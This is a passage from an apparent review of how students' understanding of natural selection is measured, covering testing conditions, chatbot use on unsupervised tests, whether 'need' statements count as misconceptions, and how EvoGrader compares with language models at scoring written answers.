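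In the final exam, one question counted towards the ordinary mark and the other was for extra credit. The researchers decided at random which question was which for each half of the class. The type of credit changed the average number of key concepts by less than 0.1 and had no statistically significant effect on misconceptions. However, the question for ordinary credit always came first. If extra credit reduced effort but practice improved students' answers to the second question, the two effects could have cancelled out.

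Timing had a clearer effect. Students used fewer key concepts in the voluntary test than in the exam, by 0.35 on the plant question and 0.25 on the animal question. The difference was statistically significant, but Sbeglia and Nehm classed it as small. They found no significant change in misconceptions or the consistency score. The misconception estimates went in opposite directions on the two questions and were far enough from zero that a moderate effect remains possible.

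Forgetting is unlikely to explain the drop in key concepts, because the evolution lessons had ended at least seven weeks before the exam and the voluntary test came soon after the exam. In 2007, Nehm and Reilly found a similar difference of about half a key concept, although their voluntary test came a week before the exam. Students in both studies scored lower on the voluntary test, whichever test came first, so a more likely reason is that students try harder in an exam.

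Sbeglia and Nehm conclude that teachers have some freedom in how they use ACORNS, because the students showed large gains in key concepts whichever final test the researchers used, though the size of the gains differed by test.

| Increase in key concepts since the first week | Plant losing a trait | Animal gaining a trait |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in the final exam | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Measured in the voluntary test | 0.91 | 0.84 |

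The gain was about a quarter smaller in the voluntary test. This difference would not mislead a teacher who only wants to know whether a class learned something. But if one teacher tests in the exam and another after it, the first class could appear to have learned noticeably more even if both had learned the same amount. The first-week test was also voluntary, so the smaller gain comes from comparing two voluntary tests and is probably a better estimate of learning.

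The change in misconceptions varied less across questions and testing conditions. By the exam, the odds that an answer contained a misconception had fallen to 22% of their starting value on the plant question and 29% on the animal question. In the voluntary test, the figures were 25% and 21%. These results did not differ reliably by sex or race.

### Whether the tests agree about learning

A test can describe a class well at one moment and still be a poor measure of how much the class has learned. Nehm, Finch and Sbeglia (2022), in *Is Active Learning Enough*, used several tests in the same course, so their results show whether the choice of test affects how much students appear to have learned. They followed 1,507 students over four spring semesters, as the course gave increasing time to active learning and to misconceptions. They did not assign students to semesters at random, but they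 adjusted for differences such as earlier biology courses and acceptance of evolution.

The students took the CINS at the start and end of the semester. They answered ACORNS questions at those times and in the first midterm exam, after the evolution lessons. In the last two semesters, they also took the CANS.

Students improved on all the tests. Across the four semesters, CINS scores rose by about 15 percentage points, or three questions out of 20. On ACORNS, students gained about one of a possible three key concepts per answer by the midterm, and a further 0.18 by the end. The table compares the size of the change in each semester. For the CINS and key concepts, it gives a measure of how much of the variation in scores is associated with the time of testing, and values above 0.14 count as large. For misconceptions, it gives the odds at the midterm as a fraction of the odds at the start,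 so a lower number means more improvement.

| Semester | CINS, start to end | ACORNS key concepts, start to midterm | ACORNS misconceptions, start to midterm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Fourth | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

On both the CINS and the ACORNS measures, students improved least in the first semester and more in the second. On the ACORNS measures they improved most in the fourth semester, but on the CINS they improved about equally in the third and fourth. The CANS results resembled those from the CINS. The difference is weak evidence of a real disagreement between the CINS and ACORNS, because their figures cover different periods and the CINS figures for the last two semesters are so close.

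The tests could plausibly diverge, because the course spent more time on misconceptions in later semesters and ACORNS measures misconceptions more directly than the CINS does.

After accounting for the time spent on misconceptions, Nehm and colleagues still found a link between the amount of active learning and the gain in ACORNS key concepts, but not between active learning and the gain on the CINS. They warn that researchers could reach different conclusions depending on which test they use. However, a result that is significant on one test but not on the other does not prove that the tests differ. The link with ACORNS was also very small, at 0.005 on the scale used in the table. Active learning and time spent on misconceptions increased together, and there were only four combinations to compare, so their effects are hard to separate.

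Differences in effort probably affected the ACORNS gains too. The first test was voluntary and the midterm counted towards the grade, so part of the early increase may have come from students trying harder. Scores rose further on the end-of-semester test, which was voluntary, so effort alone cannot explain the improvement. The gain over the whole semester is the safer figure because it compares two voluntary tests.

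### Chatbots and unsupervised tests

All these comparisons assume that students wrote or chose their own answers. Sbeglia and Nehm's students worked online outside the classroom, and the researchers relied on them to follow an instruction not to use notes, the internet or other people. Both 2022 studies appeared before ChatGPT was released that November, so they cannot show how scores change when a chatbot can give students a fluent explanation of how salamanders lost their sight within seconds.

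The effect on measured learning depends on how many students submit a chatbot's answers and when. For example, the average CANS scores were 10.9 before a course and 15.3 after it. Suppose that 10% of students, who would otherwise have had average scores, use a chatbot and get all 24 questions right.

| When they use a chatbot | Average before | Average after | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.9 | 15.3 | 4.4 |
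| Only after the course | 10.9 | 16.2 | 5.3 |
| Only before the course | 12.2 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| Both times | 12.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 |

Chatbot use can make a course look better or worse than it was. If it is equally common on the pretest and the posttest, both averages look too high but the gain looks too small.

A researcher could exclude some chatbot users by leaving out students who got everything right on the first test or finished implausibly fast. But perfect scores on the second test have to stay in, since some students really do learn the subject. If chatbot use were common on both tests, this rule would remove more chatbot users from the first test than from the second, which would inflate the gain.

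Written answers are not necessarily safer from chatbot use. A good chatbot answer would contain the key concepts and no misconceptions. It would probably also explain the salamanders and the cheetahs equally well, which on ACORNS would look like an expert's consistency. The finding that the type of credit hardly matters may not hold when students can use chatbots, because they have more reason to use one when the answer counts towards a grade.

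A supervised test removes most of this uncertainty. The students in the comparison of humans and cheetahs wrote their answers individually in class. In a large course, a teacher could test a random group under supervision, before and after the lessons, and compare its scores with those of students who took the same test at home. The supervised scores would better measure what students can explain on their own. Lower scores in the supervised group would not prove that the others had used chatbots, since notes, extra time and a quieter room could also have helped them.

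## When an answer about purpose or need should count as an error

A student who writes "polar bears have thick fur to keep warm" may be using shorthand for natural selection, meaning that bears with thicker fur survived the cold better and had more cubs, so thick fur became common. Another student may write the same sentence believing that bears developed thick fur because the cold made them need it, which is the most familiar misconception about natural selection. A scorer sees only the sentence and must still decide whether to count it as an error.

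Counting answers about need as errors can change a class's results considerably, because need is the misconception scorers find most often in ACORNS answers. In one large set, about 23% of the answers contained it, compared with 11% for acclimation and 4% for use and disuse.

### How the CINS and ACORNS treat need

On the CINS, the claim about need is in the answer options, so a scorer has nothing to interpret. In one option, for example, the finches' changing needs cause mutations, which is wrong on any reading. Six of the 20 CINS questions (4, 6, 8, 13, 19 and 20) have a teleological theme or teleological distractors.

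Even on the CINS, the word "need" is not a reliable sign of this misconception. Students who think that organisms can always get what they need to survive are wrong about limited resources, not about purpose. Students may also react to the word more than to the sentence around it. In the 2002 article on the CINS, Anderson and colleagues describe an interview with a student they call Kim, who chose an option because of the word "need". If Kim already believed that need drives evolution, the distractor worked as intended. But Kim may only have thought that "need" sounded right in a question about survival, and the answer sheet would look the same either way.

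ACORNS scorers have to interpret students' own words. The rubric qualifies its category for needs and goals with the word "inappropriate", which implies that some statements about purpose are acceptable. Two scored answers printed in *EvoGrader* suggest which statements scorers accept. One student wrote that any mutation that let a bird's wing work more like a flipper would be advantageous, and scorers recorded no misconception. In the other answer, about cactus spines, scorers marked the phrase "such as to prevent itself from harm" as need, although the word "need" does not appear.

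Both students referred to the trait's function. The first used it to explain why a mutation would spread, and the second to explain why the spines developed at all. The scorers seem to have judged the role that purpose played in each explanation, which is harder than checking for particular words.

### Kampourakis's argument

Until recently, many researchers used "teleological" to name a type of mistake. *Darwin’s tales*, a study of how children's books present evolution, lists teleological reasoning among the common misconceptions and describes it as taking a trait's function to be the reason the trait exists. In *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, Kampourakis (2020) argues that this usage is misleading and admits to having used the word that way in earlier work.

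The argument starts with the question of why we have a heart. One answer is about evolution: hearts gave our ancestors an advantage, and selection made them common. Another is about development, in which certain cells of the embryo turn into heart muscle. The third is "in order to pump blood", which is a teleological explanation. Kampourakis asks whether it can also be a scientific one, and uses a population of green and brown beetles in a brown habitat to show that it can:

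1. Brown colour is present in the population.
2. Brown colour conceals the beetles that have it.
3. Concealment is an advantage, because birds catch fewer of the concealed beetles.
4. Selection therefore favours brown colour.
5. Concealment is therefore a cause of the presence of brown colour in the population.

If the fifth step is right, it is also right to say that the beetles are brown in order to be concealed. The concealment that explains today's brown beetles happened to their ancestors, so the step does not put the effect before the cause, even though a beetle has to be brown before its colour can hide it. That earlier concealment explains why brown beetles are common now, but not why the first one was brown, which was due to mutation.

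In this kind of explanation, which Kampourakis calls selection teleology, a trait exists because selection favoured it for its past benefits. In design teleology, a trait exists because of an intention or a need. The cause may be an outside agent's intention, as when a student writes that Nature turned the beetles brown to save them, or it may lie in the organisms themselves, as when a student writes that the beetles turned brown because they needed to hide. Both versions are wrong for organisms, although explanation by an outside designer is correct for aeroplanes, whose wings exist because engineers wanted the planes to fly.

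People who explain a trait by its purpose first infer from what the trait does that it exists for that purpose, and then infer how it came to exist. Kampourakis accepts the first inference and locates the misconception in the second. Students can make this mistake without religious belief in a creator, because they may treat an animal's parts like machine parts without thinking about who made them.

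Saying that something exists "in order to" do something is legitimate only when there is a history of selection behind it. A pile of rocks may widen a river delta, but it is not there in order to do so. A body part can also be useful without selection ever having favoured it for that use. History matters because the same structure can be used differently in different species. Eagles use their wings to fly and penguins use theirs to swim, while ostriches do neither.

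Kampourakis adds that the answer about the heart is acceptable only if the person refers explicitly to evolutionary causes. By that standard, a student who writes only that polar bears have thick fur to keep warm has not made a mistake but has not explained the fur either, so a scorer should record neither a misconception nor a scientific idea.

### Objections to the argument

The philosopher Robert Cummins, whom Kampourakis quotes, denies that traits evolve because of their functions. Competing versions of a trait usually have the same function. Thin fur also keeps a bear warm, so that function cannot explain why thick fur replaced it. Thick fur spread because it kept bears warmer. Kampourakis answers that the two views can be combined, and that for teaching it is better to link functions to selection than to let students link them to design.

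This answer doesn't fully meet the objection, but Cummins's point is a reason to withhold credit from the bare sentence about fur, not to mark it as a misconception. A student who writes "to keep warm" has left the differences among bears out of the explanation, and may or may not fill that gap by appealing to need.

Ware and Gelman (2015), in *The Importance of Clarifying Evolutionary Terminology Across Disciplines and in the Classroom*, reply to a commentary in which Kampourakis made the same distinction. They accept the distinction but suggest not using the word "teleology" for selection, because the word draws attention to function as the driving cause. They also point out that selection teleology applies to populations but not to individuals. A polar bear cub inherits thick fur because of its parents' genes, not because the fur is useful, and it could inherit a harmful trait in the same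 way. "It has thick fur to keep warm" can therefore be a fair summary if "it" means the species, but a mistake if "it" means one cub.

Much of this dispute is about terms. Kampourakis and his critics would all reject an explanation in which need creates the fur and accept one in which furrier bears leave more cubs. They disagree about answers that give the trait's purpose but never say how it arose.

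### What experts say

If biologists also talk about purpose, counting all such talk as error will attribute misconceptions to people who have none. Ware and Gelman write that even experts such as biology instructors use imprecise language about evolution. In one American college course on evolution and health, students learned to look for teleological statements in their reading. Some picked out a sentence in a book by Daniel Lieberman, a Harvard professor of human evolution, that begins "adaptations evolve to promote health, longevity, and happiness", but the class concluded from the rest of the paragraph that he was describing selection. On another occasion, a student said that walking upright evolved so that early humans could move with less energy, and the class judged this to be design teleology.

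The two sentences have much the same form, but Lieberman had a paragraph to show what he meant and the student had one sentence. The class may have judged the student correctly, but the wording alone did not justify treating the two sentences differently.

Purpose language may not always be harmless, even though experts use it. Professional physical scientists accept more false statements about purpose in nature when they have to answer quickly, which suggests that the intuition survives years of training and has to be held in check. Biologists seem to manage this when they have time to write. The ten biologists who answered the same written questions as undergraduates expressed hardly any misconceptions. A careful scorer is therefore unlikely to find many misconceptions in experts' full explanations, but the risk is greater with short answers, which students often write.

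### The case for marking need anyway

A teacher with 300 answers to read cannot interview every student who writes "need". Marking all such statements as errors is quick, and there are good reasons to think it would usually be right.

Students who appeal to need often make other mistakes. The student who wrote about cacti also made an acclimation error, and Shtulman found that people who picture a whole population transforming appeal to need more often. Appeals to need also persist after instruction. In one study, children and adults took a ten-minute tutorial on variation, inheritance and selection. Adults and children aged seven or older learned the principles well, but participants of all ages explained adaptations by need, growth or creation nearly as often afterwards as before. A test that recorded only scientific ideas would not have shown this.

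Scorers can also apply the category consistently. Two people scored more than 10,000 written explanations for the ideas in the ACORNS rubric, including need. Their agreement was above 0.81 for every idea on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. However, two scorers can agree on every answer and both misread what students meant, and a computer program trained on their scores will repeat the misreading.

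The best evidence on what students mean comes from asking them. *Lexical Ambiguity in Evolutionary Discourse* (2011) reports a study of five words with both everyday and scientific uses: "pressure", "select", "adapt", "need" and "must". In ordinary speech, a person adapts to a new job within weeks, whereas in biology a population adapts over generations. "Must" is ambiguous in another way, since a student who writes that the bears "must have had a mutation" may only be making a guess about the past. (The study did not include "fit", which students often take to mean "strong".)

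"Learning the Language of Evolution" examined what biology majors meant by "pressure", "select", "adapt", "need" and "must" when they explained evolutionary change. The students wrote 1,282 explanations on a computer system, which then asked them what they had meant by these words. Without prompting, 81% of the students used at least one of the five. Raters judged most of the first answers scientifically inaccurate, and for most answers the follow-up did not change their judgement. They did change their judgement of a sizeable minority, usually because the follow-up made an unclear answer clear. They reclassified far fewer answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

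These results are a reason to suspect need statements, but not to count all of them as errors. They combine five words, so they do not show how often students used "need" without holding the misconception. That proportion may also change as students learn, so counting every need statement as an error could misstate their progress. Suppose that 40 students in a class of 100 use need language before a course, and 30 of them believe that need causes traits. After the course, 30 still use need language, but only 10 of them hold that belief. A scorer who marked all need language as an error would report a fall of a quarter, although the misconception had fallen by two thirds.

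### Four answers under two rules

The invented answers below respond to the question of how polar bears with thick fur evolved from ancestors with thinner fur. Under the broad rule, a scorer marks any statement about need or purpose as a misconception. Under the narrow rule, the scorer marks a statement only if it gives need as the cause of the trait.

| Answer | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Follow-up question |
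|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Polar bears have thick fur to keep warm." | 1 | 0 | How did thick fur become common? |
| B. "They got thick fur because they needed it in the cold." | 1 | 1 | How did needing thick fur lead to having it? |
| C. "The bears needed thick fur to survive. Some were born with thicker fur, and they had more cubs, who inherited it." | 1 | 0 | What if no bear had been born with thicker fur? |
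| D. "It got colder, so over the years the bears' fur got thicker and thicker." | 0 | 0 | What made the fur thicker from one generation to the next? |

Three of the four students have a misconception under the broad rule, but only one does under the narrow rule. The rules differ on A and C. Student C uses "needed" to describe a condition for survival and then explains selection correctly, so the broad rule is almost certainly wrong about C. The follow-up would confirm this if the student replied that the bears might have died out. If the student instead replied that thick fur would have appeared anyway because the bears needed it, that would show a mixture of ideas that neither the original answer nor the narrow rule had revealed.

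Answer A is hard to score because the student may hold either view. If the student answers the follow-up by saying that furrier bears left more cubs, "to keep warm" was shorthand. A student who says instead that the bears' bodies responded to the cold did make an error, and the broad rule caught it only by luck.

Both rules count B as an error, which is a reasonable reading of "because they needed it", but a student who gives B might answer the follow-up by explaining that bears with thin fur froze. Neither rule counts D as an error, because it doesn't mention need or purpose. A student who gives D may be describing the average bear correctly or may think that every bear changed, and only the follow-up would show which.

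Kampourakis proposes a classroom exercise that could also help with an answer like A, though nobody had tested it when the article appeared. Students first explain why dolphins and sharks have streamlined bodies, and "to swim fast" seems to explain both. The teacher then asks why sharks have gills and dolphins do not. If animals have whatever features they need, two animals that live under water should not breathe so differently. Students who rely on need have no good answer, while those who think in terms of selection can point out that dolphins descend from land animals with lungs.

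The narrow rule is better for measuring how common the misconception is, provided that scorers also count unclear answers like A separately. The ACORNS rubric doesn't allow this because its marks are yes-or-no, but the raters in Nehm and Schonfeld's interviews could give ambiguous evidence a score of 0. The broad rule is more useful for choosing which students to question further.

A teacher can mark a statement about need as unclear or mistaken without banning the word "need". *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* describes proposals to use students' ideas about need as a starting point. According to these proposals, comparing selection to a designer can help students move towards the scientific account, once they understand that nothing in the process plans or intends the result.

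### Whether teleological reasoning predicts learning

Need statements would deserve more attention if the thinking behind them made natural selection harder to learn. A 2017 study tested this in two successive classes on evolutionary medicine, which applies evolution to health and disease, at a selective public research university. On the first day, 190 students completed a survey, and 129 gave complete answers at both the start and the end of the course.

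The researchers measured understanding with the CINS. To measure teleological reasoning, they asked students to rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree): that evolutionary changes arise in response to the needs of organisms, that natural selection shapes health and longevity, and that it shapes healthy inclinations. The survey also asked about religion, acceptance of evolution and parents' attitudes to evolution.

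During the course, the average CINS score rose from 14.1 to 16.4 out of 20, and agreement with the teleological statements fell from 3.8 to 2.4. Among students who had started with the same CINS score, teleological reasoning predicted the final score, but religion, acceptance and parents' attitudes did not. A student one standard deviation higher on teleological reasoning scored about 0.24 standard deviations lower on the final CINS, or roughly three quarters of a question.

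The measure of teleological reasoning in this analysis came from the end of the course, when students also took the final CINS, so "predicted" is too strong a word. Students may have rejected the three statements because they had learned more about natural selection. The measure also overlaps with the test, since anyone who believes that need drives evolution will tend to choose the CINS distractors that express this belief. Two of the three statements are about whether selection favours health, so a student could agree with them without thinking that need produces traits. The study had no comparison group, and few of its students rejected evolution.

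The college course in which students discussed Lieberman's sentence was part of a 2022 study. To avoid the overlap, the researchers left the six teleological questions out of the CINS score. They measured teleological reasoning by students' agreement with 20 unscientific statements about purpose in nature, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Among the 48 students in the analysis, those who agreed more with these statements at the start tended to score lower on the other 14 CINS questions, with a correlation of −0.65. By the end, the correlation was −0.38. But once the researchers accounted for students' first CINS scores and other factors, teleological reasoning no longer predicted the final score. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a link as modest as the one found in 2017.

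The course also tried to change how students thought about purpose by having them practise identifying design-based statements and rewriting them as evolutionary explanations. Average agreement with the 20 statements fell from 3.0 to 2.0 on a five-point scale. Scores on the six teleological CINS questions rose from 36% to 59%, and on the other 14 from 64% to 73%. A comparison class in human physiology showed no significant change, but it did not teach the principles of evolution, so the gains could have come from ordinary evolution lessons. The students had also spent a semester learning which statements about purpose their teacher would reject, so some may have got better at spotting them without changing how they thought traits arise.

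## Scoring written answers by computer

A trained person needs about four minutes to check one ACORNS answer for nine ideas. For 300 students who each answer two questions, that comes to 40 hours. EvoGrader, a free website introduced in 2014, automatically checks answers for the same nine ideas, usually within an hour for the whole class.

### How EvoGrader learns from scored answers

EvoGrader's developers gave the program 10,270 explanations that people had already scored, and it identified which words tend to go with which marks. The developers did not write rules for recognising each idea. The paper *EvoGrader* reports that the explanations came from 2,978 people, ranging from students not majoring in biology to professors of evolution. Two people scored the explanations, originally for other research, and agreed on a final set of marks. This work took about 685 hours.

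The program first turns each answer into a list of word counts. It usually drops very common words, such as "the", and very rare ones, and it can count "adapt", "adapting" and "adaptation" as one word. Programmers call the result a "bag of words" because it doesn't record word order.

Nine classifiers then each mark one idea as present or absent. A classifier has a weight for each word in its dictionary. It adds up the weights of the words in an answer and marks the idea as present if the total passes a threshold. Suppose the classifier for variation gave "mutation" a weight of 2 and "different" a weight of 1, with a threshold of 1.5. An answer containing "mutation" would pass, but one containing only "different" would not. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts the weights until its marks match the human ones closely enough.

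Ignoring word order can mislead a program like this, as two invented sentences show:

> The moths changed because they needed to hide, not because some were born dark.
>
> The moths changed because some were born dark, not because they needed to hide.

A human scorer would mark "need" as a misconception in the first sentence and not in the second. But both contain the same 14 words, so a program that counts single words has to give them the same mark.

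Five of the nine classifiers, including the one for need, count pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words. The other four, for variation, competition, limited resources and non-adaptive ideas, count only single words. Pairs such as "had to" and "so that" were important for detecting need. Counting pairs would hardly help here, because the two sentences share 12 of their 13 pairs. The pairs that differ, "hide not" and "dark not", are so rare that they are unlikely to be in the program's dictionary.

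Students who write "needed to" in an explanation are probably seldom denying that need was the cause, so word counts can work well in practice.

The developers trained the classifiers on nine tenths of the answers and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested every tenth. For five of the ideas, they also removed answers that the program had misclassified and trained it again. Some of those answers had been marked incorrectly by people or contained spelling mistakes, but removing them makes any later test on the same collection too easy. The developers therefore also tested the program on 2,200 new answers, half to ACORNS questions and half to another researcher's question about orchid leaves.

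### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to judge such a program is by its accuracy, the percentage of its marks that match the human ones. Accuracy can be misleading when an idea is rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers contain a misconception, a program that always marks it "absent" is right about the other 900, so it is 90% accurate even though it never finds the misconception.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

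kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two scorers would agree if each kept the same number of "present" and "absent" marks but assigned them to answers at random. Here the program marked every answer "absent" and the human scorers marked 90% of them "absent", so chance agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

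A program that finds 80 of the 100 misconceptions and wrongly marks 20 of the other answers is 96% accurate. Both the program and the human scorers mark 10% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78. This program's accuracy is only six percentage points higher than the useless program's, but its kappa is much closer to 1.

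On the new ACORNS answers, EvoGrader's kappa was above 0.81 for eight of the nine ideas, a level researchers often describe as "almost perfect", and 0.72 for the ninth, acclimation. EvoGrader also sorts whole answers into four types: scientific, mixed, mistaken, or no explanation. Its label matched the human label for 88% of the answers.

### EvoGrader against language models from 2024

EvoGrader can score only the ideas for which it has thousands of scored examples, whereas a general-purpose language model can work without any because a teacher can paste in the rubric. Pan and Nehm (2025), in *Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations*, tested how well this works by having EvoGrader and six language models score 1,000 ACORNS answers, which already had human scores, for the nine ideas. The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and five open-weight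 models, which anyone can download and run.

Every model got the same basic prompt, which contained an instruction to act as a helpful teacher's assistant, the rubric's text on one idea, and directions for formatting the mark. The prompt included no separate set of scored student answers to learn from. The table averages the kappas that Pan and Nehm report. The number after an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

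| Scorer | Average kappa, six scientific ideas | Average kappa, three misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| EvoGrader | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 0.14 |

All the language models did worse at scoring misconceptions than scientific ideas, and the smaller open models did worst. Gemma 2 matched the human marks for acclimation in only 31% of the answers, whereas marking it absent from every answer would have matched them in about 90%.

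Accuracy was also misleading in the results for use and disuse. Llama 3 8B was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o (96.5% against 96.3%), but its kappa was lower (0.43 against 0.69). Few answers contained the idea, so Llama could miss many of those answers with little effect on its accuracy.

GPT-4o made 703 errors in total and EvoGrader made 160, although the accuracies in the article's results table give totals of 680 and 162. Pan and Nehm report error rates of 0.0781 and 0.0178 per student response, but they divided by the number of marks, 9,000, so these are rates per mark. GPT-4o made about 0.70 errors per answer and EvoGrader about 0.16.

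Errors like these can change what a teacher concludes about a class. The published figures imply that about 10% of the answers contained the acclimation misconception and that GPT-4o marked it in about 21%. A teacher relying on GPT-4o would have thought the misconception was roughly twice as common as it really was, while EvoGrader's figure would have been about right.

Some of the errors are debatable. One printed answer explains how a plant came to contain the substance pulegone, and EvoGrader matched all nine human marks. GPT-4o differed on three because it also marked heredity, competition and acclimation. But the student had written that "through generations of reproduction, the new labiatae all contain this material", which a biologist could reasonably count as heredity, as five of the six language models did. EvoGrader could learn from thousands of examples how human scorers judge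 borderline answers, while GPT-4o had only the rubric.

Pan and Nehm also do not state whether any of their 1,000 answers were among the 10,270 used to develop EvoGrader. Both sets came from earlier studies, and EvoGrader would have had an unfair advantage on any answers that were in both.

The scores are consistent with such an overlap. For eight of the nine ideas, EvoGrader's kappa was higher in 2025 than in the 2014 test on new answers, and for use and disuse it rose from 0.85 to a perfect 1. The program made about 160 errors per 1,000 answers in 2025, compared with about 283 in 2014. An easier set of answers or later improvements to the program could also explain the difference. Even at the 2014 rate, EvoGrader would have made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4o, so the gap would probably have existed without an overlap, though an overlap may have widened it.

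The comparison set EvoGrader, which was trained on thousands of scored answers, against general language models with no training on the task. EvoGrader's lead therefore shows the value of that training more than any advantage of counting words. Pan and Nehm accept that better prompts, worked examples or further training might close the gap. They call their own prompts very basic, but also write that months of prompting never brought a language model up to EvoGrader's level. They suggest that the models' weaker performance may be partly due to learning from news articles and blogs that describe evolution imprecisely.

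### Newer models, worked examples and fine-tuning

GPT-4o is now an old model, and later studies have tested newer ones and given them more help. The study closest to the ACORNS task is *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026). It used two biology questions for Israeli high-school students, one about how carbon monoxide from smoking makes exercise harder and one about how anaemia does. A rubric listed ten ideas that a full answer should include, each marked as present or absent.

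The language models received ten scored examples for each idea, five with the idea and five without. The researchers compared the models with a second human expert and with a version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. They had fine-tuned BERT (continued its training) on scored answers from 669 students. The test answers came from 152 other students. The table shows how many of the ten marks differed from the first expert's, averaged across weak, middling and strong answers.

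| Scorer | Smoking question | Anaemia question |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 3.86 |

GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o, and the small fine-tuned BERT model beat both. Errors were concentrated in partly correct answers. When an answer contained four to seven of the ten ideas, the GPT models usually got more than two marks wrong, while BERT averaged at most 1.5 errors and the human expert at most 0.5. This is a concern for tests of natural selection because many students give partly correct answers.

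The researchers reused prompts designed for GPT-4o in an earlier study, which may have made the newer models less accurate. Claude was the best of the prompted models on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question. On anaemia answers that contained none of the ten ideas, it got more than five marks wrong on average. Because the two questions are nearly the same problem, a poor match between prompt and model seems a more likely cause than a limit of the model itself. Companies have since released stronger models than any of these.

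*RAMP*, a small physics study by Luedeke, Spiro and colleagues, found a similar pattern. It looked for sentences expressing the belief that acceleration means only speeding up or slowing down, never changing direction. Prompted GPT-5 found more of these sentences than a fine-tuned BERT-type model did, but it also wrongly marked more of the others. The fine-tuned model did better overall, missing one of the eight sentences with the misconception and wrongly marking six others. With so few such sentences in the test, one more miss would have changed the result noticeably.

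The advantage of fine-tuning also appears in a much larger set of results. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's answers to the same ten questions. Models of the GPT type, which learn by predicting the next word, agreed with human scorers substantially less than models of the BERT type, which learn by predicting a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Some of the questions that people found easiest to score were among the hardest for the models. Most of the GPT-type models in these studies belonged to the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so the averages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

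Prompted models have done well on other tasks. Frohn and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models*, found that several ready-made models scored answers to many high-school maths and English questions almost perfectly, and that more detailed rubrics improved the results. Language models graded Estonia's national school-leaving essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026). These successes do not necessarily carry over to ACORNS, because a model that grades essays well overall may still misjudge whether "so that" expresses a misconception.

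A good rubric seems to matter in science too. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write out the rules they used to score science answers. The rules often differed from those of human graders and relied on shortcuts. The models scored more accurately when given detailed rubrics that reflected how people reason about the answers.

Developers can also fine-tune a large language model, which combines its general knowledge with training on the scoring task. In *Learning from Scoring Disagreements*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen, an open model, extra training on difficult cases. On one set of science answers, this improved its agreement with human scores by up to 3.9% over ordinary fine-tuning.

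Fine-tuned Qwen models also won a 2026 competition in using rubrics to score German school pupils' science and maths answers. The winning team rewrote the rubrics as checklists and decision trees, added background knowledge and combined the votes of several models (Gombert, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring*). Detmar Meurers, who leads the team, argues in IWM's *AI grades student answers* (2026) that reliable scoring requires specialised methods like these, not just a general AI application. Meurers has an interest in that conclusion, but prompted models also competed and did not win.

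The most informative test for natural selection would be to fine-tune a current language model on EvoGrader's 10,270 explanations and compare it with EvoGrader on answers neither had seen. Because both would have learned from the same examples, the result would show whether EvoGrader's word counts are still good enough.

### What agreement with human scorers leaves open

Even a program that agreed perfectly with its human scorers (a kappa of 1) would repeat their mistakes, such as misreading harmless shorthand about need. When the two disagree, the human score is sometimes the doubtful one. Luedeke and colleagues asked their experts to re-examine some of the sentences that the program had marked as misconceptions but the experts had not. The experts said that several could easily have counted as misconceptions. Interviews provide another check, and computer scores of written explanations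 have agreed with them moderately well.

EvoGrader is also less reliable on questions unlike those it was trained on. It found 52% of the answers containing the acclimation misconception on the orchid question, compared with 74% on ACORNS questions. About 9.7% of the orchid answers contained the misconception, but EvoGrader would have reported about 5.3%. On the ACORNS questions, it would have reported 10.2% instead of the true 10.6%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A class percentage can therefore be nearly right even when the program misses about a quarter of the answers that contain the misconception.

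Language models can try to score answers to any question, but they too have trouble with new ones. Gombert and colleagues call unfamiliar questions a central remaining problem, even for the fine-tuned systems in the competition. A teacher who writes a new question should score a sample of the answers by hand before relying on a program to score the rest.

Computer scoring may be unfair to students who spell poorly or write in a second language. If a student writes "mutashun", a program that counts words probably won't count it, because the misspelling is not in its dictionary. EvoGrader's developers removed misclassified answers from its training set, and some of those answers may have been examples of how weak spellers write. Language models can often interpret misspelled words correctly, but Hardy argues that children's phonetic spelling is still harder for them than for a human reader.

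Neither the 2014 tests of EvoGrader nor Pan and Nehm report separate results for students writing in a second language. Overall agreement could be high even if a program made many errors in scoring a small group. If a program made 0.2 errors per answer for 90% of a class and 1 error per answer for the other 10%, the average would be only 0.28.

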